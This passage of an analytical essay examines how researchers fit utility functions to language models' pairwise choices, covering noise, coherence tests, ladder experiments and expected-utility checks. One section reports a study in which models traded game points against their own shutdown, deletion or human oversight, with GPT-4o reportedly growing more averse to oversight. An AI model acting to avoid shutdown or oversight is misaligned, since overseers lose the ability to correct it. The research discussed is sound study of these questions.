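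Even with these conventions fixed, a gap has a size only relative to the noise, so it measures how consistently the language model picks one outcome over the other. That may not match how much the model cares, if it cares at all. Temperature shows this most clearly. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 76% and "B" 24% at temperature 1.0. At 0.5, with the same weights, it gives "A" about 91%, and the fitted gap nearly doubles. At zero, the answer never varies. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities at different temperatures correlate almost perfectly, but a correlation doesn't depend on the unit, so it would be just as high if every gap had doubled. Order effects aren't random noise, but they also shrink the gaps by pulling the averaged rates towards 50%.

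Comparisons can also be easy for reasons unrelated to their importance. A language model will presumably pick $11 over $10 almost every time, although the extra dollar matters little, and it would probably choose each sum over a kayak about equally often. The direct comparison then implies a large gap between the sums, while the comparisons with the kayak imply a small one. The model can produce both results only if the draws are correlated, so that whatever raises the value of $10 on one occasion also raises the value of $11. Thurstone saw this problem in judgments of handwriting, since a judge in a generous mood will rate both specimens higher. With σ at 1 and a correlation of 0.75, a true gap of 1 means the higher-valued option is chosen 92% of the time, and a fit that assumes independence would estimate the gap as 2.

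Researchers can check for this. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) studies Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. For each pair of chatbots, it compares the odds in direct votes with the odds implied by their results against shared opponents. Making the same comparison for $10, $11 and a range of other outcomes would show where the 2025 gaps depend on the assumption of independence.

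When outcomes have little in common, the gap between their utilities is probably still a rough guide to strength of preference. It would be surprising if a model that chose one unrelated outcome over another 99% of the time had a weaker preference between them than between a pair it split 55 to 45. Showing that a gap twice as large means a preference twice as strong requires separate evidence, such as choices between gambles. That evidence matters most for calculations that use the size of the gaps, including the exchange rates between human lives.

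### Answers that never vary

With σ at 1, the probability that x beats y in all 20 of 20 answers is 71% if the gap between their utilities is 3, 95% if it is 4, and more than 99% if it is 5. When x does win all 20, a larger gap always fits slightly better, so no gap maximizes the likelihood for this pair. Other comparisons can limit the gap if x and y each sometimes win and sometimes lose against outcomes between them, but an outcome that beats everything has no such limit. Cattelan notes that a sports player who wins every match gets an infinite score unless the statistician adds a penalty for extreme values. The program that picks whichever outcome comes first alphabetically always answers a given comparison the same way, so the order of its utilities is certain, but the sizes of the gaps depend on the fitting software.

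Unanimous answers are common in practice. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to choose between 144 teaching scenarios, two at a time. The scenarios were based on 48 principles that a panel of education experts had developed and rated. For each principle, one scenario followed it, one was neutral and one contradicted it. Autenrieth presented all 10,296 pairs in German, ten times each, five in each order. GPT-5.1 chose the same scenario all ten times in 73.9% of pairs. It split five to five in another 9.9%, as would a model that always answers "A". The remaining pairs, about 16%, had rates in between and provide most of the information about the size of the gaps between utilities.

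The fitted utilities run from 6.62, for automatically adapting material for a visually impaired learner, to −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior. If every σ were 1, a gap that wide would mean that GPT-5.1 picks the second scenario over the first less than once in 10³⁰ answers. Ten answers cannot establish a probability that small. That estimate comes from adding up many smaller gaps, and it depends on the shape of the bell curve and on the fitting procedure. The second scenario's low rank is much better supported than Autenrieth's reading of −9.65 as a strong rejection, because the minus sign depends on where the fit puts zero.

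For comparison, Mazeika and colleagues describe their utilities as lying roughly between −3 and 3, on a list that includes an asteroid devastating the Earth. The two studies have different scales, so their numbers don't show that teaching styles matter more to GPT-5.1 than global devastation matters to GPT-4o.

The adaptive choice of pairs in the 2025 study helps here because it concentrates the questions on close pairs, where answers vary. After the last round, researchers can optionally add "pseudolabels", which treat the fit's own confident predictions about unasked pairs as answers, and then fit again. This step is less helpful because the pseudolabels add no new data from the language model but can change the size of the gaps.

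### Few numbers, many choices

For 500 outcomes, the 2025 method fits 500 μs and 500 σs, or 998 free parameters once the zero and the unit are fixed. There are 124,750 possible pairs, about 125 per parameter. Mazeika and colleagues asked about roughly 9,000 of them, which is still about nine per parameter. The model has too few parameters to store each answer separately, so a good fit has to compress the answers. With only four outcomes, there would be six free parameters for six pairs, and a good fit would show very little.

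The education study fits 286 free parameters to 10,296 pairs of scenarios. The fitted utilities rank the more popular scenario higher in 92.79% of pairs. The fit used these same pairs, but there are 36 for each parameter, so memorisation can't explain much of the result. The fit misses 742 pairs, fewer than the 1,018 that split evenly and so have no more popular scenario. Because the study asked about every pair, question selection isn't a concern, but this doesn't resolve the problems with the scale's zero and unit or with unanimous answers.

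### Other choice models

A simpler version gives every outcome the same σ. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, October 2026) uses it in a study of how to implant false beliefs in a model for research. Training a finished chatbot on invented documents damages it in other ways, so Nutter and colleagues trained the earlier, pretrained model and added ("grafted") the resulting weight changes onto the finished one. They fixed σ at 1 and fitted 500 μs by maximum likelihood to 12,500 comparisons. Instead of sampling answers, they used the model's probability for each answer. This eases the problem of unanimous answers, because 99.9% and 99.99% are different data, while 20 samples would usually be unanimous in both cases.

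They then used the fit to measure damage, with a score that is 0 if the fit predicts an even split on every pair and 100 if it predicts every choice with certainty. For the model Qwen3-14B, the score fell from 65.3 to 33.4 after direct training and to 44.5 after grafting. Grafting did less damage by this standard, but the fit doesn't show what kind. Choice rates move toward 50% both when outcomes become closer in utility and when answers become noisier, and because σ is fixed at 1, the fit represents both changes as smaller utility gaps.

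The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which has slightly fatter tails. The chance that x beats y becomes 1/(1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y))), where s is an outcome's score. Adding score gaps therefore multiplies the odds. If x beats y 76% of the time and y beats z 76% of the time, the odds are about 3.2 to 1 for each pair and about 10 to 1 for x over z. The model then predicts that x beats z 91% of the time, while the Thurstonian model predicts 92%. Telling these two predictions apart would take about 2,000 answers on that one pair. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same curve with a different unit, in which a 200-point lead gives a 76% chance of winning.

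*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes Bradley-Terry estimates as nearly identical to those from a Thurstonian model with a shared σ. The two models' predictions differ at extreme probabilities. If x beats y 99% of the time and y beats z 99% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that z beats x about once in 9,800 answers, and the Thurstonian model about once in 600,000. Switching models will therefore hardly affect the ranking or the gaps between close outcomes, but it can affect the distance between the top and bottom of the list.

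A larger departure is to replace the single ranking with a mixture of rankings. Suppose a model answers a third of the time by the ranking x, y, z, a third by y, z, x and a third by z, x, y. It then picks x over y, y over z and z over x, each 67% of the time. A single set of utilities would give all three outcomes the same value, so the model would look indifferent even though it follows a strict ranking every time. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings to their data. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking. The gains were largest for the runaway car and the half-lives. For the runaway car, Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, which protected children and pregnant women. Chawla and colleagues offer the mixture as a description of behaviour and acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar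 data.

### Where the word "utility" comes from

Two of the questions that Chawla and colleagues asked have nothing to do with preferences. The formulas that score jokes also score cities, but a city's score summarises the model's judgments of population, including its mistakes, and is not a utility. One model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, ranked Denver third in two of its component rankings and 41st in the main one. On the question about the runaway car, the model names the person to sacrifice, so a high score means that the person is more likely to die, and asking whom to save instead would reverse the scale.

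Thurstone's first requirement was that the researcher specify which attribute people are judging, such as weight, shade of gray or excellence, before they compare specimens. Cattelan lists studies that used these models to scale the attractiveness of faces, the unpleasantness of sounds and the risk that aircraft wiring will fail. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), an acoustics paper, gives the same formula that Mazeika and colleagues use, for scales of quality, distortion or loudness.

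In the 2025 study, the word "prefer" in the question determines the attribute. The formula would fit equally well whether the language model's answers expressed its own preferences or estimated what most people would welcome.

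## How coherent the choices are, and what coherence shows

The Thurstonian model assigns a utility to every outcome even when the answers are inconsistent, so the utilities mean little unless the answers fit them. Economists have long had ways to check whether choices fit a utility function, and researchers were applying them to language models two years before Mazeika and colleagues published their results.

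### Earlier tests of rationality

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a standard laboratory task: dividing 100 points between two goods, such as meat and tomatoes, at prices that changed from round to round. A shopper who buys bundle X when they could have afforded bundle Y reveals that they like X at least as much as Y. They contradict themselves if, at other prices, they buy Y when X would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that some well-behaved utility function fits a whole set of purchases exactly when the set contains no contradictions, either direct or through a chain of bundles.

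Chen and colleagues did 100 runs of 25 rounds in each of four settings: food, risky assets, payments now or in a month, and payments to the model or to a stranger. In each setting, 81 to 95 runs had no contradictions, and a sample of Americans who did the same tasks was slightly less consistent. Luck can't explain the model's consistency, since 99.9% of simulated participants who chose at random contradicted themselves.

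However, this consistency depended on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the average consistency score in the stranger setting fell from 0.997 to 0.698. A score of 0.7 means that the contradictions disappear only if we ignore all alternatives that would have cost more than 70% of the budget. In the food setting, offering 11 ready-made bundles instead of letting the model divide the budget freely lowered the score from 0.999 to 0.780. People's scores also fell after these changes, but not as much.

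A perfect score doesn't require much of a value system, because a very simple rule can also pass the test. A shopper who always spends 50 points on each good never makes contradictory choices, whatever the prices, and a utility function fits those purchases perfectly. The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated for GPT-3.5 Turbo are slightly more complex, since they imply spending more on whichever good is cheaper.

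In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) treated rationality as a set of skills. They listed 64, including arithmetic, transitivity and ignoring sunk costs, and wrote multiple-choice questions, with one correct answer each, for 49 of them. They tested 14 models. Those with fewer than 40 billion weights did not reliably beat random guessing, and GPT-4 Turbo did best. A high score shows that a model can work out what a consistent chooser would do, but the model's own choices may still be inconsistent.

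### Decisiveness, cycles and fit

The 2025 study involves no prices or correct answers, and its outcomes have little in common. Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence in three ways and compared each measure with model scale, for which they usually used a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

One measure of coherence is decisiveness, which Mazeika and colleagues plot as a model's average confidence across pairs and treat as a proxy for completeness. It rises with MMLU score. They acknowledge that decisive preferences could still be arranged at random. For example, a chooser that flips a coin once for each pair and always repeats the result is perfectly decisive, but its choices need not form a ranking.

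They therefore also sampled triples of outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. This rate falls steeply with scale, to below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. The third measure, held-out accuracy, rises with scale.

For comparison, the first four rows of the table show calculated scores for some simple choosers on a list of 500 outcomes. The calculations assume 20 answers per pair for confidence, one answer per pair for cycles, and a fit that recovers the ranking if there is one.

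| Chooser | Average confidence | Triples that form a cycle | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin for every answer | 59% | 25% | 50% |
| Flips a coin once per pair and repeats the result | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Picks whichever outcome comes first alphabetically | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Follows a fixed ranking, but flips a coin for each answer when two outcomes are within 40 places of each other | 94% | 0.9% | 92% |
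| GPT-4o, as reported | 90.3% | Below 1% for the largest models | 92.0% |

Neither coin-flipper comes close to a cycle rate below 1%, and a model can't reach one by being decisive alone. But the chooser in the fourth row gets below 1% while answering at random on 15% of all pairs, and its held-out accuracy is about the same as GPT-4o's. Most triples from a list of 500 contain outcomes that are far apart, and these rarely form cycles even if the chooser has no preference between close neighbours. The list has about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 1% would still leave more than 200,000 cycles. The 2025 figures are good evidence that large models sort outcomes into a broad order, but much weaker evidence that they have a definite ranking within, say, any group of 40 neighbours.

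Utility functions also fit newer models' choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports 28 fits across seven models and four topics (religions, animals, countries and policies). Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4% and never fell below 88.9%, and the models passed checks for transitivity. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6%, while the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 93.4%. Size may stop mattering once a model is competent enough, or held-out accuracy may be too easy a test to show further improvement.

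### One ranking with less noise

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the trend with scale as value systems emerging in larger models. A less dramatic explanation is that small and large models have the same ranking, and the large models' choices reflect it with less noise.

Suppose that outcomes x, y and z have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in every model, and that models differ only in σ, the width of each outcome's bell curve. The Thurstonian formula then gives the following results, where y beats z as often as x beats y:

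| σ | x beats y | x beats z | Average confidence | Chance that one answer per pair forms a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 64% | 59% | 24% |
| 2 | 64% | 76% | 68% | 20% |
| 1 | 76% | 92% | 81% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 99.8% | 95% | 0.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, confidence rises from near chance to 95% and cycles almost disappear. On the full list of outcomes, held-out accuracy would also rise, because less noisy answers favor the wrong outcome less often. All three trends appear even though the utilities are the same in every row.

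Changing the temperature can have much the same effect within one model. If a model answers as in the row where σ is 1, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a cycle from 10% to about 1.4%. The weights stay the same, so the model can't have acquired any values in the process.

Small models' choices can be noisy for several reasons. The smallest model in the 2025 study may barely follow the question. Many of the others have fewer than 40 billion weights, the size below which Raman and colleagues found that models guessed, although most are newer and better trained than the models in that test. A small model that often picks a letter because of its position will also look undecided when researchers average its choices over both orders.

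The noise explanation still requires a ranking, so it doesn't support the artifact reading. It does cast doubt on the word "emergence", because the trend would then show that larger models give less noisy answers. The trend wouldn't show whether the ranking behind those answers is a set of values or a good summary of what people write.

Two experiments could help show whether larger models have new values or just answer more reliably. The first is to ask small models about each pair hundreds of times. If their errors are random, the majority answers should form a ranking that has few cycles and resembles the one in larger models. If the cycles remain, the small models lack a single ranking. The second experiment is to make the same three plots for a factual question, such as which of two cities has more people. If decisiveness, cycles and fit improve with scale in the same way, the trend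 probably reflects how well models answer comparison questions of any kind.

### Why a good fit can be cheap

Some philosophers think that even a perfect fit would not be evidence of values. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites Yoaav Isaacs's *Duty and Knowledge* (2014) for the argument that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices.

No utility function fits a cycle of preferences, and random answers to questions about 500 outcomes contain millions of cycles. Suppose a model picks a kayak over $10, $10 over a mug, and the mug over the kayak. We can remove this cycle by redescribing the outcomes after seeing the choices, so that "a kayak instead of $10" and "a kayak instead of a mug" count as different outcomes. With enough redescription, some utility function fits any set of choices. Mazeika and colleagues rule this out by fixing the 500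 texts in advance and giving each text one utility wherever it appears. A good fit was therefore not guaranteed, so the objection that some utility function fits any set of choices doesn't apply to their results.

A better version of the argument concerns outcomes that are not on the list. The held-out choices are new pairs of outcomes that the fit already covers, and a fit to 500 outcomes makes no prediction about a 501st. If someone wants a kayak because they enjoy paddling, we can guess that they would prefer a sturdy kayak to a leaky one, and that they would be more likely to choose a kayak over a horse if the kayak were sturdy. We can't make such guesses from a list of 500 numbers. Ajayi and colleagues argue that the real test of values is whether they extend to new cases in this way, and they built an experiment to test this.

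### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues began with 510 outcomes from the 2025 study. They removed outcomes with no quality that can vary by degree, such as the legal rights of AIs, and outcomes that vary only in quantity, such as sums of money. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome, which made a seven-step scale with the original in the middle. They told the model to vary quality or magnitude, for example from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one.

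A second model, GPT-5.5, then checked the ladders. It compared the rungs of each ladder in pairs, looked for changes in anything other than the intended quality, and tried to put the shuffled rungs back in order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed all three checks. The check for unintended changes was lenient. Only nine ladders clearly passed it, but Ajayi and colleagues also kept any of the 115 ladders with inconclusive results that passed the other two checks.

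Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations, each a model with reasoning (writing out its thinking before it answers) switched on or off. In each configuration, the model compared all seven rungs of every ladder with the same 30 statements, such as other outcomes from the 2025 list, ten times in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per configuration, each showing how often the seven rungs of one ladder beat one statement. A better version of an outcome should never do worse against the same statement, so a coherent chooser's curve should never fall. Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity.

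On average, only 59.5% of the curves passed. The pass rate ranged from 10.1% for a base model (one that has only been pretrained) to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, yet the better rung often did worse against an unrelated outcome.

A model's choices can form a cycle. Suppose a model prefers an excellent generator to a good one, the good generator to a kayak, and the kayak to the excellent generator. No utility function fits all three choices. The ladders test for cycles where they are most likely to occur, in triples that contain two nearly identical outcomes. A random triple from the 2025 list will rarely contain such a pair.

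Ajayi and colleagues also found no reliable improvement with size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano passed on 25.3% of its curves, the larger Mini on 54.1%, and the full model, the largest of the three, on 41.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, passed on 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one, but three models from one family are too few to show this.

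The ladder study's results are also compatible with coherence increasing with model size over a wider range. The 2025 study included models with as few as half a billion weights, while the smallest in the ladder study has about three billion. In direct comparisons between rungs, accuracy increased with size in the GPT-5.4 family, from 95.8% to 98.4% to 99.0%. The ladder results are stronger evidence against the expectation that coherence will keep improving until it is perfect than against the claim that it improved at all.

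### What the ladder score measures

Strict monotonicity is a harsh test because a curve fails if a single rung does slightly worse than the one below it, even when the other six follow the right order. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge this and report more lenient measures, which gave much higher scores. The best-fitting curve that moves in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates (an isotonic R² of 0.93), although a steadily falling curve would also get the maximum score on this measure. A test that detects only rising trends was significant for 77.2% of the curves.

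They also checked whether knowing the rung helps to predict choices. For each ladder, they fitted a simple model to 80% of the pairings of rungs and statements and used it to predict the rest. Given one answer in which the rung won and one in which it lost, the fitted model 91.8% of the time rated a win as more likely in the one the rung won (the held-out AUC). When they shuffled the rungs, this fell to 66.4%. The language models evidently respond to quality, though with many local reversals.

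Ajayi and colleagues used a temperature of zero, so the model always gave its most probable answer. This removes random variation from sampling, but it can also make small reversals look large. Suppose a model gives a probability of 51% to choosing the fourth rung over a kayak and 49% to choosing the fifth. At temperature 1.0, the two rungs would win about equally often, but at zero the fourth always wins and the fifth always loses. An appendix to the study describes two checks that would help separate noise from larger violations, but the main results don't include them.

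The score also has the opposite fault, because it counts a flat curve as coherent. If a model prefers curing a disease to any generator, every rung loses, the curve stays flat, and the model is scored as coherent without having faced a difficult choice. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, has notably flat curves and the lowest rate of significant rising trends.

We can see how much this might matter by assuming the worst, namely that every curve without a significant trend is flat and passes automatically. Subtracting those curves gives the lowest possible pass rate among the rest. The table does this for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning:

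| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off → on | Curves with a significant rising trend, off → on | Lowest possible pass rate among those curves, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 13% → 46% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 44% → 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 24% → 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 62% → 66% |
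| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% | 69% → 65% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% | 74% → 61% |

On the original score, reasoning helps five of the six models. After the correction, the gains remain large in the GPT-5.4 family, but Nemotron's small gain becomes a small loss, and Claude no longer leads. GLM does worse with reasoning on both scores. Reasoning seems to help the GPT-5.4 family a lot, but there is little evidence that it helps models in general.

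The base model's 10.1% is probably due more to the scoring method than to the model. An appendix attributes such low scores to strong trends in the wrong direction, but the test that detects only rising trends was significant for 87.4% of the base model's curves, so most of them must trend in the right direction. Ajayi and colleagues scored this model, unlike the other 15, from its answer probabilities. If they used the exact probabilities as win rates, ties would almost never occur, and even a tiny dip would make a curve fail. Without the base model, the average rises from 59.5% to 62.8%.

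Scores also varied by topic. With reasoning off, models passed on 38% of curves about personal freedom, 40% of those about religion, and 68% of those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would affect all topics equally, and that the models may instead reproduce disagreements in their training text. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison rests on few ladders, with one for religion, three for personal freedom, and four for life and species. Noise also wouldn't affect all topics equally, because it has the most effect where outcomes are nearly tied, and some ladders will have more near ties with the 30 statements than others.

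Nearly all the models score well above chance. If each rung won or lost at random, only 8 of the 128 possible patterns would pass, or about 6%. The models still score well below what we would expect from a chooser with a precise value for each outcome, and flat curves inflate their scores.

### Trade-offs between points and shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, studied choices with consequences for the model itself. They told eight models to maximise their points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also carried a penalty: shutdown, deletion, human oversight, reduced computing power or restricted capabilities. In the sixth, choosing 2 also earned the model free time. The penalty or reward had 11 levels, from 0 (none) to 10, and each model answered 50 times at every level.

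A model that gives weight to both earning points and avoiding shutdown should accept a brief shutdown for an extra point and refuse a long one. Mikaelson and colleagues looked for this pattern in 48 combinations of model and consequence. They classed one as an adaptive trade-off, in which choices changed greatly but smoothly as the level of the consequence rose, and four as threshold trade-offs, in which choices switched sharply. They counted these five as meaningful coherence. Another 17 showed weak trade-offs and 26 showed none. They conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures.

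The 26 combinations without a trade-off are weak evidence for this conclusion. In 14 of them, the model's choices did not vary. The prompt states that the goal is to maximise points, so a model that always picks 3 is following its instructions. It is also coherent, because a utility function that ranks points above everything else fits all its choices. Such a model may be indifferent to shutdown, or it may have treated the penalty as part of a puzzle.

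The "weak" label is also misleading in many cases because, as with the ladders, a model can fail a test of shape even when it responds strongly and mostly in the right direction. To qualify as adaptive, a combination needed a statistically significant effect, an effect size above 0.8 and a smooth curve that moved in only one direction. Of the 17 weak combinations, 12 had significant effects larger than 0.8 and failed to qualify as adaptive only because of the shape of their curves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from always choosing 3 to never choosing it as capability restrictions increased, with an effect size of 3.56, but it counts as weak because the change was uneven.

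The only adaptive case is Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to capability restrictions, but the prompt for that penalty defines the scale by the length of a shutdown, apparently because of a copying error. Gemini may therefore have been responding to shutdown, restricted capabilities or both.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid penalties only to earn more points in later rounds. They repeated the experiment but told the models that this was the final round, which should remove that motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed its behaviour. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight and began to avoid it at about level 4 instead of level 7, even though oversight could no longer reduce its future points. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which might suggest that it had been protecting its future score. But the estimated effect shrank only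 from −0.20 to −0.16, and the smaller sample, with 10 answers per level instead of 50, could explain the loss of significance.

GPT-4o's shift is harder to reconcile with a fixed dislike of oversight. If the shift holds up with more data, a sentence strengthened a trade-off that it should have weakened or left unchanged. This is better evidence against stable preferences than the overall count of 5 in 48, which depends heavily on how Mikaelson and colleagues defined their classes.

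### How good fits and failed curves can both occur

A curve on a ladder has six steps, and one bad step fails it. A model that got each step right 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 60% of its curves, which is almost exactly the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. GPT-4o's held-out accuracy in the 2025 study is also 92%, but the two 92% figures measure different things, so the match is partly a coincidence. The calculation still shows that a model can fail 40% of these curves without being very inconsistent.

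The studies also sample different parts of the ranking. Held-out pairs from the 2025 list are usually far apart, while neighbouring rungs of a ladder are close by design. A model that orders distant outcomes consistently but close ones inconsistently would do well on the first test and badly on the second, as would the chooser that flips coins for outcomes within 40 places of each other.

The game differs from both because Mikaelson and colleagues instruct the model to maximise points and then offer a reason not to. A model could rank its own shutdown low on the questionnaire and still accept it in the game because the instructions take priority, much as people follow rules at work that they wouldn't choose. The summary reading predicts this kind of difference between settings, and the internal-value reading is compatible with it if the model also values following instructions.

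Within the broad order, it is unclear whether the model has a single ranking with some noise, which would cause errors mainly between options it ranks almost equally, or whether its preferences are incomplete. With incomplete preferences, it might prefer an excellent generator to a good one but have no view on whether either is better than a kayak. If forced to choose, it may then give answers that change with the wording.

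The ladder data could help decide between these possibilities. If the model has one noisy ranking, reversals should become rare as the rungs get further apart, because the difference in utility grows while the noise stays the same. If there is a gap in its preferences, reversals should continue across many rungs, perhaps even between the worst and the best. A model that chose a broken generator over the kayak, and the kayak over an excellent generator, would be very hard to describe with a single utility function, even if that function predicted its choices between mugs and lives well.

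## Whether the utilities obey expected utility theory

Decision theorists use lotteries, options that yield one of several outcomes with given probabilities, to measure the gaps between utilities. Someone who would trade a guaranteed kayak for a 5% chance of cutting global poverty, but not for a smaller chance, shows both that they prefer cutting poverty and how strongly.

### How lotteries produce a scale

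Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser who meets four conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of a lottery's outcomes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models against these conditions. Completeness and transitivity mean the same for lotteries as for outcomes that are certain. Continuity requires that if x ≻ y ≻ z, some mixture of x and z is exactly as good as y. This rules out treating z as so bad that even the smallest chance of it is unacceptable.

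Independence is the most demanding condition. If a chooser prefers x to y, then replacing y with x in any lottery should make the lottery better. Someone who prefers a kayak to $10 should prefer a coin flip that gives a kayak on heads and a mug on tails to one that gives $10 on heads and a mug on tails. The mug comes on tails either way, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

We can now build a scale by giving the best outcome, say a 10% fall in global poverty, a utility of 1 and the worst, say you receiving $10, a utility of 0. The kayak's utility is the probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between getting the kayak for certain and a lottery that gives the poverty reduction with probability p and the $10 otherwise. If p is 5%, the kayak's utility is 0.05.

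In a coin flip between poverty reduction and the kayak, independence lets us replace the kayak with the 5% lottery that the chooser considers equally good. The coin flip is then as good as a 52.5% chance of poverty reduction, so its utility is 0.525, the average of the two outcomes' utilities, 1 and 0.05. The general proof repeats this substitution for every lottery, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a version in the proof-checking language Lean.

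On this scale, the expected utility property (that a lottery's utility equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities) holds by construction. Changing the utilities of poverty reduction, the kayak and the $10 from 2, 1 and 0 to 900, 1 and −5 preserves their ranking but not this property. With the original numbers, a coin flip between poverty reduction and the $10 averages 1, the same as the kayak. With the new numbers, it averages 447.5, far above the kayak's utility of 1.

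### Why the 2025 utilities could fail the test

The 2025 scale is derived from noise in choices instead of from lotteries, so checking whether it has the expected utility property is a real test. Even a chooser who meets all four conditions on average could fail it.

Suppose a chooser has the lottery-based utilities above (1, 0.05 and 0) but picks poverty reduction over the kayak, and the kayak over $10, 98% of the time in each case. The Thurstonian model makes these two gaps equal and puts the kayak halfway between the others. For the expected utility property to hold, a coin flip between poverty reduction and $10 would need the same fitted utility as the kayak. But this chooser would trade the kayak for a 5% chance of poverty reduction, so they would easily prefer the coin flip, and its fitted utility would be much higher than the kayak's.

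Failing the expected utility test could therefore mean that the chooser doesn't weigh outcomes by probability, or that choice noise is a poor measure of the utility gaps between outcomes. Passing would be more informative, because it would suggest that the gaps inferred from noise roughly match those inferred from choices between lotteries. The coherence tests don't guarantee this match, since they mostly concern the order of the outcomes.

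### Stated and implicit lotteries

In *LLM economicus?* (2024), Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo had already used utility theory to measure language models' economic biases. Mazeika and colleagues instead checked whether utilities fitted to general outcomes would extend to lotteries over those outcomes.

The researchers used two kinds of lottery. A stated lottery gives the probabilities, as in "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". An implicit lottery describes an uncertain event and leaves the model to judge the probabilities, as in a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, where the winner could be any of several candidates. They asked the model to compare each lottery L with other options, fitted a utility U(L), and measured how far U(L) was from the probability-weighted average of the utilities of L's outcomes.

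Suppose, for example, that $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and $0 has −1. A lottery with an 80% chance of $100 should then have a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. If a kayak has a utility of 0.3 and every σ is 1, the model should pick the lottery over the kayak 58% of the time. If it does so only 42% of the time, that comparison alone would put U(L) at about 0, an error of 0.6. Since 0 is halfway between the utilities of the two prizes, the model is treating the 80% chance as if it were 50%.

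The average error falls as models become more capable. Its correlation with MMLU score is −87.4% for stated lotteries and −67.6% for implicit ones, where −100% would be a straight downward line. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models behave more like expected utility maximisers. They argue that models can't be handling the implicit lotteries by simple "plug-and-chug" use of probabilities, because the questions don't include any.

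### What a cruder method would score

Simpler habits can also reduce the error, so a falling error doesn't show that a model weighs outcomes by probability. A model might just rate a gamble between a good prize and a bad one somewhere between the two. The table gives the average error for several ways of scoring a two-prize lottery. The calculation draws the prizes at random from outcomes whose utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which roughly matches the range of −3 to 3 in the 2025 study.

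| How the chooser scores a lottery | Average error if every lottery is 50–50 | Average error if probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the two prizes | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway between the prizes, whatever the probabilities | 0 | 0.28 |
| A random point between the prizes | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| The utility of the better prize | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| A random utility unrelated to the prizes | 0.98 | 1.03 |

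In the 2025 study's charts, errors range from roughly 0.3 to 1.0 for stated lotteries and 0.2 to 0.9 for implicit ones. The weakest models therefore do about as well as a chooser who assigns lotteries random utilities, and the best do about as well as one who sets each lottery's utility halfway between those of its prizes. If most of the lotteries were 50–50, like the published example, the second chooser would score perfectly without using probabilities.

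This comparison is rough, because the actual prizes may be closer together or further apart than random ones. Noise in the fitted utilities also adds error, so even a true expected utility maximiser would not reach zero error. But Mazeika and colleagues do not report the error of a halfway rule on their lotteries, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from weighing probabilities. Some of it probably comes from larger models giving less noisy answers, which would reduce the error under any sensible rule.

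A model could also have a low error on the implicit lotteries without estimating any probabilities. Suppose three possible Democratic candidates have utilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Whatever their chances of winning, the weighted average is between 0.4 and 0.7, so a model whose utility for "a Democrat wins" is anywhere in that range has an error below 0.3. Its utility might fall there because the party and its candidates appear in similar contexts in the training text.

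A better test would keep the prizes fixed and change only the probability. As the chance of $100 rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, an expected utility maximiser's U(L) should rise in equal steps, while the halfway rule would give the same value each time.

### Testing independence directly

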